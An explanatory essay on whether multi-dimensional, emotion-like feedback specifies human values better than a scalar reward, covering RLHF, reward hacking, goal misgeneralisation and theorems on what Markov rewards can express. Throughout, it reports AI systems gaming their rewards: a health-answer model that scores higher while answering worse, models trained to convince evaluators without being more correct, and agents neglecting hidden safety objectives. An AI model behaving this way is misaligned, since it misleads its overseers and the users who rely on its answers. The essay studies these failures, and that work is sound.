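# Can emotion-like, multi-dimensional feedback specify values better than a scalar reward?

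## Scalar reward, affect-like signals and how to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each step, or each finished piece of work, the agent receives a single number, called a scalar reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects higher numbers in future. Animals learn from more varied feedback. Fear, disgust, hunger and pain have different causes and push an animal towards different behaviour, and since the late 1990s a fairly small group of researchers has built artificial agents whose feedback copies some of that variety. An affect-like signal is a feedback signal modelled on the function of an emotion or a bodily need. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, is explicit about this. The question is whether several such signals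 can specify what people value better than one number can.

A household robot that tidies a kitchen could get a single score for each job, or it could get four readings: whether it finished the job, how much danger it caused, whether it spread anything dirty, and whether a person nearby became distressed. If the robot quickly wipes the counter with a cloth that has just touched raw chicken, and frightens a toddler while doing so, the single score might be 6 out of 10. The four readings would include a high mark for the task and bad marks for contamination and distress, so an engineer who reads the log could tell what went wrong. It is less clear that the robot itself learns more from the four readings, since most learning algorithms need one number to determine whether an action should become more or less likely. A set of several numbers like this is a vector reward, and the rule that turns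 them into one number, such as a weighted sum or the lowest of the four, is the scalarisation.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. A penalty for broken vases solves that case, but nobody can list everything in a house that the robot should not damage. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, built a small simulation with such a penalty. Their robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid and gets 0.5 for cleaning each of two patches of dirt, 1.0 for reaching the exit and −1.0 for breaking a vase. A robot that cleans both patches, breaks one vase and leaves gets a total of 1.0, the same as one that walks straight to the exit and cleans nothing. An agent given only the total could not tell these two runs apart, but this does little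 harm in the simulation because the rewards arrive step by step and the agent can learn which square lost it a point.

### Learning from one number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the learning loop with a thermostat. The thermostat observes a state (the room's temperature), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward of +1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, is close to random at first, and the temperature swings wildly. Actions that lead to reward then become more frequent, and after many rounds the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

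The next reward alone would make a short-sighted target, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less. A learned prediction of the return is a value function:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes now, E is the average over what may happen afterwards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, as Hilpert and colleagues set it for their grid, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.6 now. To improve its predictions, the agent adds the reward it receives after each step to the discounted prediction for the new state, then subtracts its old prediction. The difference is called the temporal-difference error. If the error is positive, things went better than predicted, and the agent raises the old prediction by a fraction of the error. The reward hypothesis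 is the assumption that every goal can be expressed by some scalar reward.

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for a kind and accurate reply to a worried parent, so developers of language models derive the reward from people's choices. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being chosen. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the language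 model from drifting too far from the original.

This feedback is coarser than the thermostat's. The whole answer counts as one action and usually gets one score. One annotator may reject an answer because it is cruel and another may reject a similar answer because a dosage is wrong, but the data records both rejections the same way. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the method is also limited to preferences that fit on a scalar scale, and that these must be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

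### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward in training leads to poor performance on the true reward, which is the one the designers care about. Researchers rarely have the true reward, so they check the result with a gold reward, a more trusted score that is not used in training.

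The gap between a scalar reward and what it is meant to measure can be wide. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer health questions. A judge model checked each answer against a checklist for that question, and the reward was a weighted sum of the items the answer satisfied. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model graded both, so the second score is not a clinician's judgment, though it is much more trustworthy than the first. The answers also became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires a referral that is easy to find.

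Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The agent learns a goal that fits the training situations, but competently pursues it in new ones where it no longer fits. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent dodges enemies and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The training levels had never separated "get the coin" from "go right". *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the same failure in a language model, which learned the position of the correct option because it was always A.

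An extra signal can help against reward hacking, since a contamination reading may catch what the cleaning score misses. Whether it helps against goal misgeneralisation depends on the training situations. In CoinRun, an extra reward for touching the coin would not have helped, because the coin would still have been at the end of every training level. Varying the levels did help. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were.

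### What engineers borrowed from psychology

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers and traces their ideas to three psychological accounts of emotion. The categorical account, which draws heavily on Paul Ekman's studies of facial expressions, assumes a short list of basic emotions such as anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. It appeals to engineers because it links each emotion to a tendency to act, such as fear to avoidance. Psychologists disagree on the list, and proposals range from 2 emotions to 18.

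The dimensional account places emotional states in a space with at least two axes, valence (how good or bad) and arousal (how activated), and sometimes a third for dominance. Positions on these axes are already numbers, which makes them easy to use in a program, but anger and disgust are hard to tell apart in this space. Appraisal theory treats an emotion as the result of evaluating an event. The person asks whether the event is new, whether it matters to their goals and whether they can cope with it, and each of these questions is an appraisal dimension. On this view, people become angry when they judge that somebody has harmed their goals and that they have some power to respond.

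In code, these ideas usually become short formulas over quantities the agent already has. One design in the survey scores goal relevance as 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. But the same name can refer to different quantities. Fear means pain or collisions in some agents, the worst value the agent has ever assigned to a state in another, and an anticipated negative temporal-difference error in yet another. Perceived control has at least as many definitions. Two agents with "fear" may therefore have little in common, so success with one is weak evidence for the other.

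### Where the signal enters

The most direct way to use an affect-like signal is to add it as a term in the task reward. This term is an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent's own state or history rather than from success at the task. A common version uses a homeostatic drive, a signal that grows as an internal variable such as battery charge moves away from its set point. The agent receives reward when the drive shrinks. Similarly, the household robot could lose points whenever its danger reading went up.

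A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and feed the danger reading into the value function, the network that predicts the return. The robot's objective then stays the same, but its predictions may become more accurate near a hot stove. Some agents use such signals in both the value function and the reward. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents that compute six appraisals as they go, including coping potential, the share of known threats that are currently out of view. All six go into the value function, and in the agents that imitate anxiety or mania they also change the reward. If one of those agents behaves differently from an ordinary one, the cause could be the added inputs to the value function or the changed reward.

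People's own emotions can also serve as feedback. Moerland and colleagues found few attempts at this, including a 2007 study by Broekens in which human emotional feedback sped up an agent's learning in a grid world. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to ask annotators several questions about an answer, or to record how it affected them, instead of asking for one overall choice. AI systems can game human reactions like any other score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

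The last point of entry is the rule for choosing actions. Here the signal changes how the agent picks among options it has already evaluated, for instance by making it explore less or by changing which goal has priority, but the agent learns nothing new from it. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent first learns how to act under different mixtures of three objectives (achievement, energy and safety). A separate network then sets the mixture from moment to moment according to the current state, and it is rewarded only for a higher goal such as long survival. Liu and colleagues call the shifting weights emotional preferences but say they are not attributing feelings to the agent. They contrast their design with the more usual one, which adds an emotional term to a scalar reward.

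### Three sources of benefit and a fair test for each

If the robot with four readings behaves better than the robot with one score, it may simply have more information. To get the contamination reading, somebody had to install a sensor or ask a person, and the single score may never have reflected what they noticed. In a fair test, both robots observe the same things, and the researchers combine the danger, contamination and distress readings into the single score, using weights tuned as carefully as the other robot's. Experiments with emotional agents have not always met this standard. Moerland and colleagues criticise two appraisal-based designs in which the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance to the goal and the baseline agent had none. That estimate should give an agent an advantage, whatever its designers call it.

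The gain could also come from the rule for combining scores. Testing this means holding the individual scores fixed and changing only the scalarisation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sets a strict protocol for language models, in which every method compared receives the same verdict on each criterion from the same judge. The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included a control of this type, which kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' scale, without new information or any emotion-like signal. A judge that looked at the whole checklist and returned one overall mark, a method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, recovered slightly more, nearly 40%. The problem in that experiment was the sum,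 since a single number produced in a different way did better.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* how a sum of rewards can be misleading even when each reward is sound. They trained models on mathematics with separate rewards for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format, and format is easier to learn. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. A Qwen3-4B model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three benchmarks before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights, and 60.7% after training with weights that shifted towards whichever reward was lagging.

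Finally, emotional content itself might help. Evolution may have shaped fear and disgust into ways of evaluating events that engineers would not have found by themselves. People who expect this often cite Antonio Damasio's patients, whose work and social lives went wrong after brain damage impaired their emotions. Testing this hypothesis requires a strict control, a rival signal with the same information, number of channels and combination rule but without the emotional design. For example, a plain estimate of the probability of injury could replace a fear signal with the particular shape that psychologists describe. The word "disgust" can itself influence language models and human raters, so a further control would keep the instructions but replace that label with a neutral one.

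Liu and colleagues' agent outperformed the fixed and handcrafted priorities they tried, which supports using weights that depend on the situation. The algorithm would be the same if it were not called "emotional". Psychology may well have usefully inspired the design, but a comparison with fixed weights cannot show that emotional content contributed to the improvement.

### What would count as better

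Most of the studies that Moerland and colleagues reviewed measured how fast agents learned or how much reward they collected. These measures don't rule out reward hacking, because an agent can also learn quickly to game its score. To specify values better, a richer signal has to reduce reward hacking under strong optimisation. Weak training hides the problem, because a model that has hardly changed has had little chance to discover exploits. In the medical experiment, a stronger KL penalty did restore the physicians' scores, but only once the model had stopped learning. For a useful comparison, researchers therefore need to train both systems equally hard, or to the same proxy score, and then compare their gold rewards. Eliminating hacking entirely is an unrealistic standard, because Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every possible randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is completely safe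 only in the trivial case where either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

The choice of gold reward can decide the outcome. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model with fixed weights scored higher on the plain average of accuracy, format and length, 75.4 to 66.8, although it solved far fewer problems. The gold reward must also be independent of the new signals. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision. A robot with a distress reading could likewise learn to keep out of sight of anyone who might get upset, and a test that relied on the same reading would give it a perfect score.

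Measuring whether an agent behaves better in unfamiliar situations requires a different kind of test, like CoinRun, in which the agent is trained where two goals coincide and tested where they differ. The test must also distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, since a robot that drops the cloth and a robot that expertly cleans the wrong room both score badly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to over 100 training pipelines, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. For language models, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the tasks, frontier models collected high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The older work on emotional agents lacked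 shared tests of this sort. Moerland and colleagues found no emotional test scenario that a different group had reproduced.

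## What a single number can and cannot express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is a claim about goals. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind added a claim about intelligence. They proposed that perception, language, social skills and even general intelligence could arise in an agent that simply learns to maximise a scalar reward in a rich environment. One example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness. To keep its score high, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, and perhaps encourage young children to make less mess. They suspect the exact reward matters little. Even an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to use vehicles, open quarries and build a corporation.

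*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that a scalar can produce some abilities, such as imitation, but warns that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up every available resource to make paperclips. The paper argues that a safe agent needs a vector reward that covers factors such as safety and ethics, and adds that animals also seem to pursue several drives at once.

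A vector reward does not by itself make the pebble collector safe. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips would be no safer, and a designer who thinks of safety can add a safety term to a scalar reward too. The argument for vectors therefore depends on whether separate numbers can do something that a combined number cannot. One fairly clear advantage is that separate numbers can be reweighted later. If the owners of a household robot have a baby and decide that danger should count for twice as much, a robot with separate predictions for cleaning and danger can immediately rescore the behaviour it knows. A robot that learned only the total has to learn again, because a total of 6 could have come from many combinations of cleaning and danger. Keeping the scores separate has this benefit even if the owners always combine them with a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues also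 make the stronger claim that a scalar cannot represent some trade-offs at all.

### A policy that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the household robot can follow three policies, each scored on the task and on safety. The reckless policy cleans everything and takes every risk, so it scores (10, 0). The idle policy leaves the robot in its cupboard and scores (0, 10). The careful policy cleans slowly, keeps away from children, and scores (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, because switching between any two raises one score and lowers the other.

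Let w be the weight on the task and v the weight on safety, where neither is negative and they aren't both zero. The policies then score 10w, 10v and 4w + 4v. The larger of 10w and 10v is at least 5w + 5v, so the careful policy never scores highest. The point (4, 4) lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and weighted sums never select a point in a dent. If the careful policy scored (6, 6), setting both weights to 1 would give it 12 and the other two 10 each.

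The minimum of the two scores does select the careful policy, which gets 4 while the others get 0. But the robot could toss a coin each morning and be reckless on heads and idle on tails. Its average scores would be (5, 5), which beats the careful policy's (4, 4) on both objectives.

| Policy | Average scores (task, safety) | Sum with equal weights | Minimum within each run, then averaged | Minimum of the average scores |
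|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between reckless and idle | (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns correspond to two standard objectives that Vamplew and Foale (2026) compare in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The expected scalarised return applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results, while the scalarised expected return averages the runs first and then applies the function. Vamplew and Foale recommend the first when the balance matters within every run, and the second when the same policy will run many times and only the overall balance matters. A family with a toddler would want the first, since safety on one day does not make up for danger on another. The second would be fine if the two objectives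 were a clean kitchen and a clean bathroom, which can be cleaned on alternate runs.

### The minimum is also one number

A defender of scalar reward can point out that the minimum of two scores is itself a scalar. The designer could calculate the minimum at the end of each run and give it to the robot as its reward, so the robot would never need to receive a vector.

This works, but the agent usually needs a memory. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, an agent's first step earns 4 points on a random one of two objectives. The agent then chooses which objective gets another 4 points, and its utility is the lower of the two totals. If the agent remembers its first reward, it chooses the other objective and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it sees only its current state, it can't tell which objective is behind. Half the time it ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0,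 so its average utility is 2.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general recipe for turning a utility over whole histories into a reward for each step, which is to pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with that step added. In the example, the first step takes the totals from (0, 0) to, say, (4, 0). The minimum is still 0, so the reward is 0. The reward for the second step is 4 if it brings the totals to (4, 4) and 0 if it brings them to (8, 0). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final minimum, so an ordinary scalar learner that can see its running totals will learn to balance the objectives. Silver and colleagues could give this reply, because in their formal set-up both the agent and its environment can respond to the whole history.

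Vamplew and Foale noticed a practical problem that earlier work had overlooked. An agent that relies on running totals still needs rewards after training, whereas an ordinary scalar agent does not. If its rewards came from motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras in a laboratory, the home where it is used needs that equipment too. A learned model that predicts the rewards can replace the sensors, but it changes which policy is best. For the random first step above, such a model would predict the average, (2, 2), and the agent would again not know which objective was behind. If a different route always gave (3, 3), the agent should choose that route and get a utility of 3, although it could have got 4 with real rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training with predicted rewards from the start if real ones will not be available after training. They present this as a problem for multi-objective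 agents, but the scalar version of the minimum needs the same totals and has the same problem.

No scalar reward can reproduce the ranking in the last column of the table, even if the reward can depend on everything that happened in the run. That column takes the minimum of the averages, which is 5 for the coin flip and 0 for each of the two policies it chooses between. An agent that maximises expected reward values the coin flip at the average of the two policies' values, so it can never value the flip above both. The ranking is not obviously irrational, since many people think that if two patients need the same indivisible treatment, flipping a coin is better than just giving it to one of them.

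A scalar reward can work even here if the designer makes the run longer. Over 100 days, a robot that alternates between the reckless and idle policies collects (500, 500), and a careful one collects (400, 400). The minimum of each robot's two totals is again a single number that depends on history. But the designer then has to keep records across all 100 days, and the robot has to learn from a reward that may arrive months after the behaviour that earned it.

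### Strict priorities

Vamplew and colleagues also give lexicographic order as an example of a goal that no scalar can represent. It ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break exact ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. A robot that put safety first would not accept the slightest loss of safety for any amount of extra cleaning.

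When outcomes vary continuously, no real-valued utility can represent such an order. Suppose safety and task can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some utility function u represents the order. At every safety level s, a finished task ranks above an unfinished one, so there is a gap between u(s, 0) and the larger number u(s, 1). The gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because every outcome at a higher level ranks above every outcome at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every safety level would have a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

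The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many policies to rank. If task scores run from 0 to 10 and any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least 0.01, the designer can use the reward 1,001 × safety + task. Any gain in safety then adds at least 10.01 to the reward, more than the 10 points a policy could lose on the task. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight on safety will give the right one the highest reward.

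But policies can also be random, so two policies can differ in safety by an arbitrarily small amount. With the same weight, a policy that is safer by 0.00001 gains only about 0.01, so it loses to one that scores one point more on the task. The designer also has to know the smallest difference in safety in advance, and a weight that worked in one house could fail in another.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the problem to an axiom of decision theory called continuity. Given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, continuity requires that some gamble between the good and the bad one is as attractive as the middling one. They replace it with an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular catastrophe, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No gamble between the good outcome and the catastrophe can then be as attractive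 as a safe middling outcome. Hausner (1954) proved that when continuity fails and the other standard axioms hold, preferences still have a utility, but it is a vector whose entries have strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to agents that act over many steps.

Few people put safety strictly first. They drive to work, which carries a small risk of death, and they let children climb trees. Almost anything a household robot does has a tiny chance of seriously hurting somebody, so a robot that gave safety strict priority would probably do nothing. If its owners would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of serious injury in return for a clean kitchen, a scalar reward with a large finite weight on safety describes their values better than a lexicographic vector does.

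### What the theorems prove about Markov rewards

Most proofs about the limits of scalar reward concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Standard reinforcement learning uses these rewards because they make planning and learning much easier.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, Abel and colleagues proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. They assumed a finite environment, a fixed discount factor, and deterministic rewards and policies, and they compared policies by their value from the starting state. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a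 lower one. In a weaker version, the acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every other policy outside the set.

One of their counterexamples has just two states and two actions, and it translates easily to the household robot. The robot starts in the kitchen and goes back and forth between kitchen and bathroom, whatever it does. In each room it wipes the surfaces with a red or a blue cloth. To prevent contamination, the owners want it to use a different cloth in each room, but they do not care which goes where. Let k₁ and k₂ be the rewards for using red and blue in the kitchen, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for using red and blue in the bathroom. Over one round, with discount factor γ, the four policies are worth:

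- red in the kitchen, blue in the bathroom: k₁ + γb₂
- blue in the kitchen, red in the bathroom: k₂ + γb₁
- red in both: k₁ + γb₁
- blue in both: k₂ + γb₂

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to k₁ + k₂ + γb₁ + γb₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make each acceptable policy worth more than each unacceptable one, because the first sum would then have to be larger. Further rounds don't change this, since they only multiply all four values by the same factor.

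Failures like this are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The designer can fix the cloth example in two easy ways. If the robot's state includes the cloth it used last, a reward of +1 for changing cloths is enough. Or the designer can keep separate totals for red and blue and take the lower one, which is zero if the robot uses one cloth everywhere and positive if it uses both. This vector of totals needs no extra sensor, since anyone who sees the robot's actions can count the cloths. All of its advantage over the scalar comes from the rule for combining the totals.

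Bowling and colleagues instead asked what must be true of a goal for a Markov reward to express it. They treat goals as preferences over probability distributions of histories, and rank one policy above another if, from some point in time onwards, its histories are always preferable. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker.

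Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: the axiom that strict priorities violate.

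These four are enough for a reward that depends on history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where A and B are two possible futures, t is a step that comes before either of them, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The earlier step may weaken the preference between A and B but must not reverse it. The cloth task violates this axiom. After red in the kitchen, blue is better in the bathroom, and after blue in the kitchen, red is better.

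Some reasonable goals violate the older axioms too. Suppose the owners want as much cleaning as possible, as long as average safety is at least 5. The reckless policy fails this requirement, so they prefer the idle one. But an equal mixture of the two just meets the requirement and gets some cleaning done, so they prefer the mixture to idleness. This violates independence, which implies that mixing in something worse never helps. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

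Completeness is also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis does not allow for values that are incomparable, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. A vector reward can leave (10, 0) and (0, 10) unranked. But the robot still has to act, and whatever rule picks its action will favour one of them in practice.

The first theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers goals that rank all policies, including random ones, using only each policy's average return on each objective, with the environment and discount factor fixed. If any scalar Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can some weighted sum of the original rewards. It follows that no scalar Markov reward can reproduce rankings based on the minimum of the averages, strict priorities, or maximising one objective subject to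 a threshold on another, except in trivial cases such as when one objective is always the lowest.

The theorem requires the reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate justify this requirement on the grounds that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. But if only the best policy matters, a scalar reward can make any deterministic policy without memory optimal. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, it only has to give +1 for the action that the desired policy would take and −1 for any other.

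Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a utility that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The theorem shows that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return that bends the original return in this way. The only changes to the return that preserve the order of all conceivable trajectories are rescaling it and adding a constant. The tenth coin should be worth less than the first, but a Markov reward can't depend on how many coins the agent already has. The restriction can disappear in some environments where states never repeat, because the state itself reveals the past. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar can represent, which is true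 if the reward can depend on history but generally false for Markov rewards.

Skalse and Abate also proved that no single ordinary reward can capture an instruction about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", in every possible environment. In a known building, a designer can list every spot with no way back and penalise the robot for going there, but the result matters for agents that have to work in unfamiliar places. Abel and colleagues similarly found that some of their own tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no reward that suits all of them. Splitting the reward into several numbers would not obviously help, because each number would still describe only what happened, not what was possible.

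Many of these limits hardly affect the usual training of language models, because the reward model scores the complete answer and the score can depend on everything in it, including the worst of its qualities. The limits matter more when a model works through a long task and receives a separate score for each step. They also matter for goals that concern many answers together, such as treating different groups of users equally well.

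### Expressing a goal and writing it down

The theorems can save designers from searching for weights on task and safety that would produce the careful policy, because none exist. Owners who want that policy should instead change the combination rule or make the reward depend on past events. In most of the cases above, they don't need to show the robot a vector. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language, in which a reward of 7 means nothing until somebody says which preferences it stands for. They consider several questions about such a language, including which goals it can express, how easily people can design goals in it, and how efficiently agents can use those goals.

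A proof that a suitable reward exists may do little to help the person who has to write it. The reward of +1 for every correct action works only if the designer already knows the correct action in every state, which leaves little to learn. Abel and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward whenever one exists. But it needs a complete model of the environment and an explicit description of the task, such as a list of all acceptable policies, which nobody could write for a toddler's kitchen.

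Bowling and colleagues' algorithm requires less, because it builds the reward from answers about which of two outcomes is better. It uses these answers to sort the outcomes and then to find, for each one, the odds at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is equally good. Even so, sorting the outcomes alone would take roughly 300,000 comparisons for a toy robot with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions, and a real camera produces far more than 1,000 different images. The answers must also satisfy all five axioms, but Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments that people's choices often violate the standard ones.

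Vector rewards have the same problem, because somebody has to define danger, contamination and distress, and each definition can be wrong. Vamplew and colleagues expect that several rewards will usually be easier to specify than one scalar that captures everything. This is plausible, because a parent can say what counts as a frightened child without deciding how many clean plates would make up for it. But the robot will sometimes have to choose between the plates and the child's comfort, so somebody must still set a weight, a threshold or an order of priority beforehand. Vamplew and colleagues offer arguments for their expectation but no experiment. A theorem about expressiveness cannot test this expectation, because whether it holds depends on the mistakes people make when they write rewards and on how agents exploit those mistakes.

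## Arguments about whether many signals are harder to game

People make mistakes when they write rewards, and training tends to produce behaviour that exploits them. The usual argument for several signals is that behaviour which exploits an error in one will probably not score well on the others. This argument depends on the signals having different errors.

### Shared errors

Suppose a language model's answers vary in true quality, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that also has a variance of 1. If both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of

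4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2.0

because quality accounts for only half of the variance in the scores. An answer with a very high score has usually had a lucky error as well as good quality.

Now let n signals score the same answer and take the average. If the errors of any two signals have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With five signals and independent errors, the variance of the error in the average score is 0.2, so an answer with an average score of 4 has an expected quality of 4/1.2, or 3.3. If the errors are correlated at 0.8, the variance is 0.84 and the expected quality is 4/1.84, or 2.2. Adding more signals would barely help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.8, and the expected quality would still be about 2.2.

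The figure of 3.3 slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because an average of independent signals reaches 4 less often than a single signal does. About one answer in 430 scores at least 4 on a single signal, but fewer than one in 7,000 do on the average of five independent ones. The last column of the table compares scores that are equally rare.

| Signals | Variance of the error | Expected quality at a score of 4 | Expected quality at the score that one answer in 430 reaches |
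|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The Gaussian assumption is optimistic, since it makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score without improving the answer. Almost every answer that scores 10 would then use the trick and have an expected quality of 0, the same as an average answer. Averaging five signals would reduce the trick's effect to 2 points if the trick raised only one of them, but would not reduce the effect if the trick raised all five equally.

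The calculation also treats answers as random draws, but an optimiser searches for high scores. A change that wrongly raises all five signals by one point raises the average by one point, while a change that wrongly raises only one of them by a point raises the average by 0.2. Training therefore favours errors that the signals share, so their errors will probably be more correlated after training than a measurement on ordinary answers suggests. Several groups have used language models to test how strongly real reward models share their errors.

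A commenter on AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that statisticians solved this problem decades ago. The commenter says the agent should lower each estimate according to its uncertainty, for example by subtracting five standard deviations, and should cautiously investigate a promising but uncertain plan before trying it. Reading a score of 4 as a quality of 2.0 is a mild version of this reduction.

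The correction works only if the agent knows how uncertain its reward is. Disagreement among several signals can indicate this uncertainty, but it reveals only the errors that the signals don't share. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, an engineer who relied on the spread of the five scores would estimate the variance of their average as 0.04, when it is 0.84.

### What the signals leave out

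Readings of danger, contamination and distress mostly measure different things, so combining them helps more by covering more of what people value than by averaging out errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a reward still leaves out. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, more of each is always better, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

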